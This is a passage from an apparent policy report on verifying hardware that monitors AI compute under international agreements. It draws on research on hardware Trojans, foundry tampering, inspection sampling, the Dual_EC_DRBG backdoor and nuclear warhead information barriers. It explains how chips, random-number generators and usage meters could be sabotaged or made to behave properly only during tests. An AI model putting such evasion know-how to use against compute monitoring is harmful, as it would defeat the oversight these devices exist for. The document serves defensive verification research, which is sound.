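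Foundries' secrecy is a bigger obstacle. *ZTEE*, an article by the blockchain company Flashbots, explains that each foundry supplies a process design kit containing its cells and manufacturing rules. Confidentiality agreements normally cover both the kit and any layout made with it. The most advanced open kit that Flashbots found was for a 130-nanometre (nm) process, while the leading factories were at about 2 nm. A chip made at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and be 5 to 10 times worse in speed or power use. OpenTitan and similar projects therefore publish much of their logic but keep the layout closed.

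Flashbots suggests a compromise in which a committee would inspect the confidential files and declare publicly that the layout follows from the published netlist and that a photograph of the chip matches the layout. A single honest member could expose a false declaration. But the foundry would choose the members, and rival states would want to appoint their own. The foundry also might not allow the photographs, since they would reveal much of the layout. Even a project with public RTL would therefore need confidential inspection at this step.

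### What the factory could change

The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. It adjusts the shapes to compensate for the way light spreads, so an inspector cannot check a mask by comparing it directly with the published layout. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes using signatures and hashes to link design files and manufacturing records to finished chips. This could reveal that someone swapped the file on its way to the foundry, but a matching hash does not prove that the foundry printed what was in the file.

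Designers can leave less free space in a chip's layout for an attacker to add a Trojan, although some Trojans need no extra space. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that counts the ways someone could add a given Trojan to a finished layout, so designers can compare defences before sending the layout to a foundry.

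Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) how to sabotage a circuit without adding a transistor or moving a wire. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts. A factory could make a gate output 1 whatever its input by swapping the type of dopant in parts of a transistor, and the wiring would still look normal.

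They tried this on a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, using layouts and simulations rather than manufactured chips. The generator encrypts one unpredictable 128-bit number with another. The Trojan fixes all of the second number and 96 bits of the first, which leaves 32 unknown bits. An attacker then has to consider

2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion

possible outputs instead of 2^128, and a computer can work through that many quickly. Because encryption scrambles even similar inputs thoroughly, the output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness.

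The chip's self-test would not catch the Trojan either. When the power comes on, the test feeds known numbers into the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of the results with the expected value. An attacker could find fixed bits that give the right checksum after about two billion simulated attempts, according to the extended version of Becker and colleagues' paper (2014). If a governance chip made its attestation key with such a generator, whoever planted the Trojan could probably work out the key and sign false reports.

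At the time, nobody had found a hardware Trojan outside research, and inspectors can detect dopant-level Trojans if they look closely enough. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made a test chip using the same principle, and they could tell its dopants apart with an electron microscope. They had to photograph the layer where the wires touch the silicon, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

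### Comparing photographs with the layout

Inspectors need to know what a chip should look like to recognise an alteration. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that without a trusted reference, interpreting chip images becomes subjective and error-prone. A published layout would provide that reference.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well the comparison works on four real chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research. Nobody could add Trojans to the chips after manufacture, so Moos altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). He changed each file so that the chip appeared to have four added cells and six replaced ones. The searchers did not know where these 40 differences were among 3.4 million cells.

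The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design. Photography took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the comparison took up to five more. The software found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms. It also found every replaced cell on the three chips with larger features, but only three of the six on the 28 nm chip.

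Those misses could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the photographs to find out which. They averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the small vertical connections called vias.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
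|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Better software fixed the original misses, although bright spots in the 65 nm images caused errors. But Moos had chosen his replacement cells at random, and a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs at 28 nm with different functions but identical via patterns, and one such pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm was nearly identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

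To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers drew up layouts of Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read its secrets. They did not manufacture the altered chips. A test program that tried a forbidden operation would expose this simple version, and hiding it behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

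Designers can address this by avoiding the easily confused cells, so that any swap has to involve cells that look different. At 28 nm this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. If the layout were published, anyone could confirm that the designers had excluded those cells.

However, this protects only against someone who swaps cells from the foundry's own library. Dorschel and colleagues say no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything it likes. They also expect cells to become harder to tell apart as features shrink, and leading AI chips have much smaller features than any of the four chips in the experiment. Inspecting a large chip would also be slow. The microscope needed about 36 hours for just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one NVIDIA H100, which measures 814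 square millimetres, would take about three and a half years. Inspecting a small governance processor made with an older process is far more realistic.

Electron microscopy also destroys the chip, so inspectors never photograph the one that goes into service. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) instead photographs mounted chips through the back with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Images from his modified consumer cameras showed blocks of memory but not individual gates. He therefore combines the images with a self-test complicated enough that any circuit able to fake it would be large enough to see. This approach detects added circuitry better than swapped cells or dopants. It also requires an exposed chip, so inspectors would have to finish before the chip is sealed in a tamper-resistant casing.

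### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample. The calculation is like the one for the gateway's traffic records, except that an inspection can miss an alteration. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and each inspection of an altered chip detects the change with probability *p*, then *n* inspections find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *pf*)^*n*.

The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance.

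| Share of chips altered | Every alteration detected (*p* = 1) | Half detected (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In the earlier example, State A hid its violation by keeping a tenth of its chips silent. If it had instead rigged the meters in a tenth of the chips, about 30 good inspections would probably have exposed it. Even 300 inspections are feasible for a small processor. At roughly 40 hours each, they would take 12,000 hours, or 50 days with ten microscopes running around the clock. Inspectors would have thousands of false alarms to check, but comparing chips would help them tell dust from tampering, because an altered mask makes the same change to every chip it prints while dust lands in different places.

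Sampling does little against spying, because a spy may need only one altered chip. Suppose State A receives 100,000 devices and one contains a Trojan that leaks data. If State A inspects 300 of them destructively, it has a 0.3% chance of finding the Trojan. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy 95,000. If inspections miss half of all alterations, even destroying the whole delivery gives only a 50% chance.

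Flashbots proposes assigning chips to buyers at random so that a manufacturer cannot direct an altered chip to a chosen victim. This works well when there are many buyers, but it helps less if the whole batch is going to one state's data centres, where a Trojan could be useful in any of thousands of machines.

An attacker would find it expensive to alter just one chip, because each mask is used to print many chips. But a mask usually carries many copies of a small chip, and if it carries a hundred, altering one copy would affect about 1% of the output. Inspectors who knew which mask position each chip came from could cover every position with a hundred inspections, one chip from each. They would still miss a chip made separately and slipped into the delivery later.

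The formula also assumes that every inspection is a new chance to detect the alteration. That is reasonable if inspectors miss things because of dust or a blurred image. If they miss a Trojan because two cells look identical, they will miss it on every chip. When half of all alterations go undetected, examining more chips solves the problem if each alteration has an even chance of being found at each inspection, but not if half of the possible Trojans are invisible to inspectors.

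Rivals would also have to agree on what an inspection found. Flashbots points out that it is hard to prove which chip a photograph of a destroyed chip shows, so someone could frame the manufacturer. Joint inspections, with both sides present from choosing the chip to photographing it, would make it harder to fake such evidence.

### Packaging and key loading

After fabrication, other companies package and test the chips. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may have access to a chip before its buyer does. Any of them could swap it for an altered one, and a dishonest testing company could pass chips it should have rejected. States can reduce this risk by guarding the chips in transit and taking their samples after packaging.

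The chip also needs a private key, and photographs of the chip would not reveal whether the factory had kept a copy. Flashbots, like O'Gara and colleagues, therefore prefers chips that generate their own keys. The memory that holds the key could accept data only from the chip's random-number generator, and anyone could confirm from a published design that it has no other input. Alternatively, a circuit called a physical unclonable function could derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. In principle, opening the chip would disturb those differences and destroy the key, though researchers need to test this more thoroughly.

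Inspectors from both states could watch each chip generate its key for the first time and record the matching public key. The later this happens, the fewer people will have handled the chip with a working key inside. But watching does not show whether the chip's random numbers are unpredictable, and Becker and colleagues' sabotaged generator would pass its tests even with inspectors watching. Each state could therefore add a secret random number of its own to the key. Neither state could then guess the key from a weak generator alone, and with common signature schemes both could check that the chip had used their numbers. A Trojan that leaked the finished key would still defeat both measures.

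### Chips that take their design after manufacture

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) avoids some of these problems. It consists mostly of general-purpose logic blocks, which a configuration file loaded after manufacture connects into a specific circuit. The manufacturer doesn't know where the meter or the keys will be, so it would struggle to plant a Trojan that targets them. States could make this harder still by buying FPGAs from ordinary stock and arranging the circuit differently on each one. Each state could also compile the configuration file from the published RTL and compare its result with the others' bit by bit, so much of the hardware could be checked in the same way as a reproducible software build.

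The FPGA itself is a closed product. The circuits that load the configuration and protect its keys are fixed at the factory, and a Trojan in them could read or change whatever the owner loads. In 2020 German researchers found a flaw in Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs that let attackers decrypt and alter the configuration file, and Xilinx could not repair it in chips it had already sold. Open compilers also support only some FPGA families.

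FPGAs are also less efficient. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto found that basic logic on an FPGA took about 35 times as much silicon as on a custom chip and ran three to five times slower. This inefficiency is acceptable for signing reports, and the proposed network gateway uses FPGAs to hash traffic. But the inefficiency would be a serious drawback for a processor that has to keep up with the data going in and out of an AI chip.

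### Dual_EC_DRBG, a flaw in plain sight

Even if a chip matches its published design, the design may contain a deliberate weakness. Many people suspect this of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST published in a June 2006 standard with support from the National Security Agency (NSA).

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

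1. It calculates *sP* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new *s*.
2. It calculates *sQ* with the new *s*, and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that result without its first 16 bits.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover a short list of candidates for *sQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *e* gives

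*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*,

which contains the generator's next secret. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and from then on they can predict every number.

The standard did not explain where *P* and *Q* came from. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that the points could hide this kind of backdoor. Publishing the design had allowed outsiders to find the weakness within 14 months, but the method remained in the standard. The security company RSA had already made it the default in a widely used software toolkit, and Reuters later reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that included making it the default.

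NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to an NSA backdoor. It published the final version of the standard without the method in June 2015, nearly eight years after the public warning. Nobody has published *e*, so the backdoor remains unproved. But in 2015 researchers discovered that someone had secretly replaced *Q* in Juniper's firewall software in 2012. The attacker had apparently taken over a weakness that someone else designed, probably to decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers.

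Rival states would have more reason to act on such a warning than RSA's customers did, and either state could refuse to install the device until the designers explained every constant. After installation, though, a state that benefits from a known flaw could use its veto over updates to delay the fix.

### How much verifiability publication adds

Publication helps most at the start of the process, when outsiders can review the RTL, rebuild the firmware and repeat the equivalence checks. These steps address the threat Rekhi and colleagues consider greatest, a dishonest designer. Later steps depend increasingly on access that publication alone cannot provide, such as access to the foundry's confidential files, to sample chips, and to the site where the chips generate their keys. Two governments could compare photographs of the chip with a layout shared in confidence, but other states could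 repeat the comparison only if the layout were published.

A published design and sampled inspections also help the verifier more than the prover. State B, the verifier, mainly fears widespread undercounting, which a few hundred inspections of a small, carefully designed chip have a good chance of exposing. State A fears that a single device will spy on it, and neither measure offers much protection against that. State A would be better protected by controlling what the device can send out, using one-way links and copies of all outgoing data.

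*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey of the available techniques, also concludes that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and using neutral third parties to deal with the industry's secrecy. But rival states would then have to find a third party they both trust, which is the same problem that led to the call for open hardware.

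## What nuclear warhead inspection shows about jointly trusted equipment

Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms-control researchers have been trying to build an instrument that two rival states can both rely on. A treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. Plutonium and enriched uranium give off characteristic radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An instrument called an information barrier takes this measurement but displays only pass or fail.

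*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes what each side in a warhead inspection needs from the measuring device. The host, who owns the warhead, must be confident that the device cannot leak secrets, even if it malfunctions. The inspector must be confident that it contains no hidden switch that would let the host pass off a fake warhead as real. In an AI agreement, the prover shares the host's concerns and the verifier shares the inspector's.

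Each side's checks on the instrument weaken the other's confidence. After a measurement, the inspector would like to take the instrument apart, but it may still contain secret data. If the host keeps it, the inspector can't rule out tampering. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), by specialists from a Russian nuclear research centre and Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes the same conflict over the casing. A shielded casing stops secrets from escaping as stray radio signals, but opening it for inspection breaks the shield. The paper proposes a casing in sections, with sensors that trigger a wipe of the data if anyone opens it during a measurement.

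### The prototypes

Some instruments test for attributes, such as whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Template comparison works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is secret.

| Device | Processor | How open it was | What stood in the way |
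|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US) | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom software, commercial electronics | Bought-in parts that were hard to check |
| AMS/IB (US) | Intel 386SX and 486DX | Russian delegations helped develop the general design | Five computers, with commercial operating systems |
| AVNG (Russia) | Two microcomputers | Specifications written jointly with the US | The host built it and controlled the demonstration |
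| TRIS (US) | 586-class | Custom software, sealed template | Inspectors could learn nothing about the template |
| UK-Norway device | ATmega2560 | Published schematics and software | Tested only in the laboratory |
| IBX (Princeton) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | Open software, partly closed hardware | Intended only for experiments |
| IBX II (Princeton) | MOS 6502 | Published cards and software | No proof yet that a particular chip is genuine |

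CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, had no general-purpose operating system, which left less code to check. Later American devices were more complicated. Engineers developed the AMS/IB for the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways for the IAEA to monitor material from weapons programmes. The AMS/IB used four computers to collect data from its detectors and a fifth to combine the results. The next version used a very simple 8-bit microcontroller as its information barrier, but the microcontroller got its data from a computer running Windows XP, which is much harder to check. A flexHEG guarantee processor would have the same weakness if it copied readings from a closed AI chip's counters.

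In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues say they know of one occasion when the US approved an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, who had no means of checking the device. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one Russian inspector said a demonstration in the early 2000s proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery.

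The Trilateral Initiative also led to a device called AVNG. American and Russian experts developed its specifications together, and a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, Russia, built it. Inspectors could test it on known samples and see the full measurements, then switch it to a secure mode that showed only red and green lights.

A rigged device might behave properly only during tests. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues) describes how AVNG's designers tried to prevent this by using one computer to take the measurements and another to control the display. Data could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer received no signal that a test was under way. A meter on an AI chip would need the same property, or it could count correctly during tests and undercount afterwards. The property would be harder to achieve there, because the chip necessarily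 has access to the program it is running.

At the demonstration in June 2009, the US observers sat in another room, gave instructions by telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera and gave them unpredictable objects to show, such as an airline baggage tag. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that AVNG identified every sample correctly and shut down as intended when the operators simulated a break-in and cut the power. The observers had good evidence that AVNG could measure plutonium, but much weaker evidence that nobody had hidden anything in it.

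Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together if they define the task narrowly and their engineers talk often. He also thinks AVNG took much too long, partly because of staff turnover, budgets and policy makers. His conclusion is encouraging for Aarne and Petrie's proposal that rivals jointly develop a secure enclosure, though the delays suggest that they should start well before they need one.

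Sandia's TRIS uses templates of only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range. One computer handles the secret measurement and another displays the result. Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant, had used an earlier system since 1994 to identify plutonium weapon cores, so the method works when the operator trusts the equipment. A foreign inspector would also have to trust the template. TRIS signs each template as a single block, so the host can't prove a template is genuine by revealing only part of it.

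Complete software documentation does not always expose a hidden switch. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* describes a short, readable program that could make a fake warhead pass. Kryukov and colleagues believed that complete documentation would always expose a switch in software, but that one could still be hidden in hardware because the available documents don't show how the silicon inside each component is arranged.

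### The UK-Norway device and IBX

The UK and Norway began joint research on warhead inspection in 2007, the first attempted by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Their final device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They published the schematics and software, but the schematics show only how the commercial chips connect, not the circuits inside them.

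Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on plutonium in 2012 and 2014. The partners still had to work out how to interpret a result outside the laboratory, where inspectors don't know what is in the container. A 2010 exercise had shown why this was difficult. The British hosts would not tell the Norwegian inspectors how the containers were built or give them plans of the facility, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool a detector there, and publishing the detector's design would not have helped them.

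In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) found a few discrepancies in how the published method analysed radiation peaks, and thought it did not account well enough for background radiation. They could probably have done the same review if the design had stayed confidential, because three of the four reviewers came from Norwegian institutions that had taken part in the project, and they used data from the device's development.

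Princeton researchers built the IBX in 2015 around the Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser) puts the cost of the whole device at $700. The Red Pitaya's makers had not published its full hardware design, although its launch campaign had promised "open instruments for everyone". The IBX also ran Linux on a modern processor, so it was not simple. Its designers wanted other researchers to use it to test ideas and look for weaknesses, and did not propose using it on real warheads.

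### A processor too old to suspect

For the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that its makers could hardly have designed to cheat at warhead inspections. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. They ran it in an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

They give two reasons to trust such a chip. It has so little computing power that a useful backdoor would be extremely difficult to hide in its software. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a hardware flaw that would defeat an instrument nobody had yet specified, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed since. Outsiders can understand the whole processor even though its manufacturer did not publish the design and the original files are not available. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit, and others have built a working replica from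 individual transistors.

The IBX II measures an object as follows:

1. A gamma ray hits a sodium-iodide crystal and produces a flash of light. The detector converts the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the gamma ray's energy.
2. One of two cards plugged into the Apple supplies the detector's high voltage. The other measures each pulse and assigns it to one of 256 energy channels.
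3. The 6502 counts the pulses in each channel until it reaches a total of 262,144. It calibrates the energy scale using thorium welding rods around the crystal, which emit gamma rays of a known energy.
4. It combines the channels into twelve broad energy bins and compares them with the template's bins.

At a typical rate of 2,000 pulses a second, the measurement takes

262,144 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 131 seconds.

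The comparison is a chi-squared test. For each of the twelve bins, the program calculates (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*, where *M* is the measured count and *T* is the template's count, then adds up the results. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, random variation of about 100 is normal, so a measured count of 10,100 adds only 1 to the total. A count of 10,500 adds 25. Glaser and colleagues calculate that the total for a genuine object would exceed 30 only about once in a thousand measurements. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly, so the two sides would have to negotiate the threshold.

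Kütt and Glaser tested the device with laboratory radiation sources. A cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby represented a fake. They made the template from 150 measurements of the cobalt, then measured the genuine and fake objects 150 times each. The scores fell into two groups that a simple threshold could clearly separate. They published the program, which is about 4,000 bytes, and the schematics of both cards. One card contains a closed high-voltage module, though they say it would be easy to replace.

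Glaser and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, and every one passed. They also proposed storing the template on a punched card. The instrument would read the card and display its hash, so inspectors could confirm at each visit that the host had not changed the template. If the host agreed to reveal certain numbers, it could cover the rest of the card with a mask, which is not possible with TRIS's sealed electronic template.

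The argument from age has a gap, because factories still make the 6502. A host could put modern circuitry in a package that looked like an old chip. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit using X-ray microscopy, or finding a way to prove its age. Such imaging should be far easier with about 4,200 transistors than with billions. The processor's age also doesn't show that the other components, such as the converter that turns pulses into numbers, can be trusted.

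### Progress since 2019

Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would accept for use on secret objects and that would also give an inspector high confidence in the result. In 2020 Glaser and colleagues wrote that inspectors had still not successfully authenticated any information barrier.

Some newer designs reduce what the two sides have to share. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that processes the secret data and the inspector supply its firmware. Each side would also bring its own unit for receiving the result. Controlling the hardware lets the host stop secrets from getting out, and the inspector knows what calculation the firmware should perform because it wrote the firmware. The inspector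 would still need assurance that the host's hardware runs that firmware faithfully.

Sandia has also developed instruments that never store a secret template. Marleau's (2025) final report on the COGNIZANT project describes a detector inside a rotating mask, with one object on each side. One half of the mask has openings where the other half is solid. If the objects are identical, the radiation the mask blocks from one is balanced by the radiation it lets through from the other, so the total count stays constant. Inspectors can open and examine the instrument, which uses a simple counter instead of a computer. During a measurement, they see only whether the count has gone outside agreed limits.

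In August 2025 Sandia's team tested two such instruments at Pantex on assemblies that resemble nuclear weapons but contain no explosives. The instruments could confirm a match and detect a difference. The tests are good progress on the measurement, but they don't show whether a rival would accept the equipment, because Sandia ran them itself. Marleau also warns that small fluctuations could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many repeated measurements.

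### Why no treaty uses these devices

States adopted neither the open devices nor the closed ones. Publishing the designs was therefore not enough to win acceptance, but the record does not show that it made acceptance less likely. A fair comparison would require two rivals that were ready to sign a treaty and could choose between an open device and a closed one.

Politics explains much of the failure. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the US were close to a model verification agreement in November 2001, before the new Bush and Putin administrations halted the work. The initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. Shea headed the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, so he knew the negotiations well but also had reason to think highly of the initiative's results.

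Kütt and Glaser instead argue that warhead measurements have been kept out of arms control by a lack of trust in the hardware and software. The two explanations can both be true. Politicians ended the Trilateral Initiative before anyone had to rely on its equipment, and AVNG was not ready to demonstrate until seven years later. If the initiative had continued, inspectors would still have needed a convincing way to rule out hidden switches.

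The UK-Norway device is even weaker evidence about rivals, because the two countries are allies and no treaty required it. Few people were working on the problem, and Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, called the field scientifically unexplored, with few laboratories and few approaches tried. Publishing a design brings limited scrutiny if hardly anyone has the time or equipment to study it.

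### Where AI chips differ

AI hardware has to work much faster. The IBX II records about 2,000 pulses a second at one byte each, or 16,000 bits per second. A flexHEG interlock might have to encrypt 800 gigabits per second, which is

(800 × 10^9) ÷ 16,000 = 50 million

times as much. A 6502 could compare a final count with a limit, but faster and more complex circuits would have to produce that count. The argument from old processors therefore offers little help with the interlock, and the nuclear record supports Cankaya's preference for sharing only parts that contain no logic.

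AI monitors would give the prover more opportunities to tamper than warhead inspection equipment does, because they would run for months in thousands of machines inside the prover's buildings. Warhead inspectors might use only a few instruments, for minutes at a time and with both sides present. But with so many AI monitors, inspectors could destroy several hundred as samples, which they couldn't do with a handful of specialised radiation detectors.

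Warhead secrets can be much smaller than AI model weights and stay sensitive for longer. Glaser and colleagues' twelve-bin template fits into 288 bits, so even a tiny leak could reveal all of it, and a warhead design may stay in service for decades. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A leak of 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years to copy it, by which time the model would be worthless. AI monitors could therefore tolerate small leaks that would rule out a warhead instrument, provided they had no access to short secrets such as encryption keys. A typical key has 256 bits, and leaking it could expose everything it protects.

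## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a design helps State B's engineers check the device, but it also helps State A's engineers look for ways to cheat. Many hardware companies keep their designs secret for this reason. Cryptographers mostly take the opposite view, which goes back to an 1883 essay on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs. He advised designers to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works, so that its security depends only on the key.

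A key makes a better secret than a chip design because it is short and random, every device can have its own, and the owner can often replace one that leaks. A design is the same in every copy of the chip, many people work on it, and nobody can change it in chips already sold. An attestation chip that follows Kerckhoffs's principle stays secure when its whole design is public, provided its private key never leaves the chip.

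The principle covers what designers should assume, but it doesn't require them to publish anything. A cautious state could build a device that would stay secure if its design were published, and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. That would make sense if secrecy hindered attackers more than it hindered reviewers.

### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions secrecy hinders attackers and defenders equally. His argument starts from a model of how products improve with testing. If defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it, the chance that one more hour of testing exposes another flaw is roughly *K*/*t*, where *t* is the number of hours of testing so far and *K* depends on how good the initial design was.

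Now suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In *t* hours, testers without the design accomplish only as much as they would in *t*/λ hours with it. More flaws remain, and someone who did have the design would find one in the next hour with probability λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have it either, so an hour of the attacker's work is worth only 1/λ as much. The attacker's chance is

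(1/λ) × (λ*K*/*t*) = *K*/*t*,

which is what it would be if the design were open. Anderson restated the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, where he cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. A flaw that takes ten minutes to find with the source code would then take 30 to 50 minutes without it, for attackers and defenders alike.

Anderson's theorem assumes that a product has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes them at once. AI governance hardware violates nearly all of these assumptions. Anderson expected real products to depart from them, and he meant the theorem to direct attention to the differences that matter.

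Publication helps defenders most before manufacture, while they can still change the circuit. Nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the factory, but State A can study its circuit for years. Anderson discusses Eric Rescorla's argument, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, that disclosing flaws may do more harm than good because patched systems become only slightly safer, while unpatched ones become trivial to attack. If so, a chip that nobody can patch would remain easy to attack once a flaw in it was disclosed.

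The number of flaws also matters. In Anderson's most extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each so obscure that finding it would take 10^9 hours on average. An attacker needs only one, which takes about

10^9 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000 hours.

Suppose a design has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker would find one after about 1,000 hours, and a defender who had tested for a million hours would have only about a 0.1% chance of having already fixed it. If the design had ten such flaws, the attacker would need 100 million hours. By limiting the number of flaws, a guarantee processor's small size might therefore protect it more than either publication or secrecy.

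States don't search for flaws at random, either. Anderson compares attackers to Wild West bandits, who could choose which bank to rob while the sheriff had to guard them all. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook, he warns that a product could withstand 10,000 hours of public scrutiny and still have a flaw that an intelligence agency would find in 1,000, because different testers find different flaws.

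The best argument for a closed design comes from relaxing another of Anderson's assumptions, that neither the attacker nor most of the testers have the design. He thought this was realistic for commercial software, where tens of thousands of outside testers soon do more work than a few dozen insiders. Very few outsiders could test a tamper-resistant casing for an AI chip, so the chipmaker's own staff would do most of the testing, with the full design in front of them. Secrecy would then slow only the attacker, whose chance of success in an hour would fall to *K*/(λ*t*).

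This advantage lasts only while State A doesn't have the design, which is unlikely under an agreement between rivals. State A would host the device in its own data centres and would want to inspect the design first, and it has good reason to reject the device if the chipmaker refuses. If the chipmaker agrees, the most likely attacker has the design, and secrecy mainly excludes outsiders who might have found and reported flaws.

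### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, law professor Peter Swire (2004) asks how "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" can both be good advice. He considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cases, which the last column of this table applies to AI chip governance.

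| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Open source | The logic and firmware of a well-designed guarantee processor |
| Large | Small | Military | The date and place of a surprise inspection |
| Large | Large | Information sharing | A new flaw that some owners have not yet fixed |
| Small | Small | Public domain | A chip's size and power rating |

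Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. State A would be in that position. If it had 10,000 devices and 1% broke down, it could take 100 apart without arousing suspicion. In a reply on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn each time. But a state that can dissect its samples in a laboratory should learn a great deal.

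Inspectors could demand the return of every broken device so that State A had none to practise attacks on. This precaution would be more useful with a closed design. A disadvantage of publishing the design is that State A could build its own practice copies, which inspectors would not have counted.

Swire also explains why armed forces gain more from secrecy than software users do. A military can warn its own side about a weakness without telling the enemy, and then order everyone to fix it. Rival states in an AI agreement have no such private channel, because each is both a defender of the system and a possible attacker. A warning sent to all the members would also reach any member that wanted to cheat.

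### Publishing the logic and varying the casing

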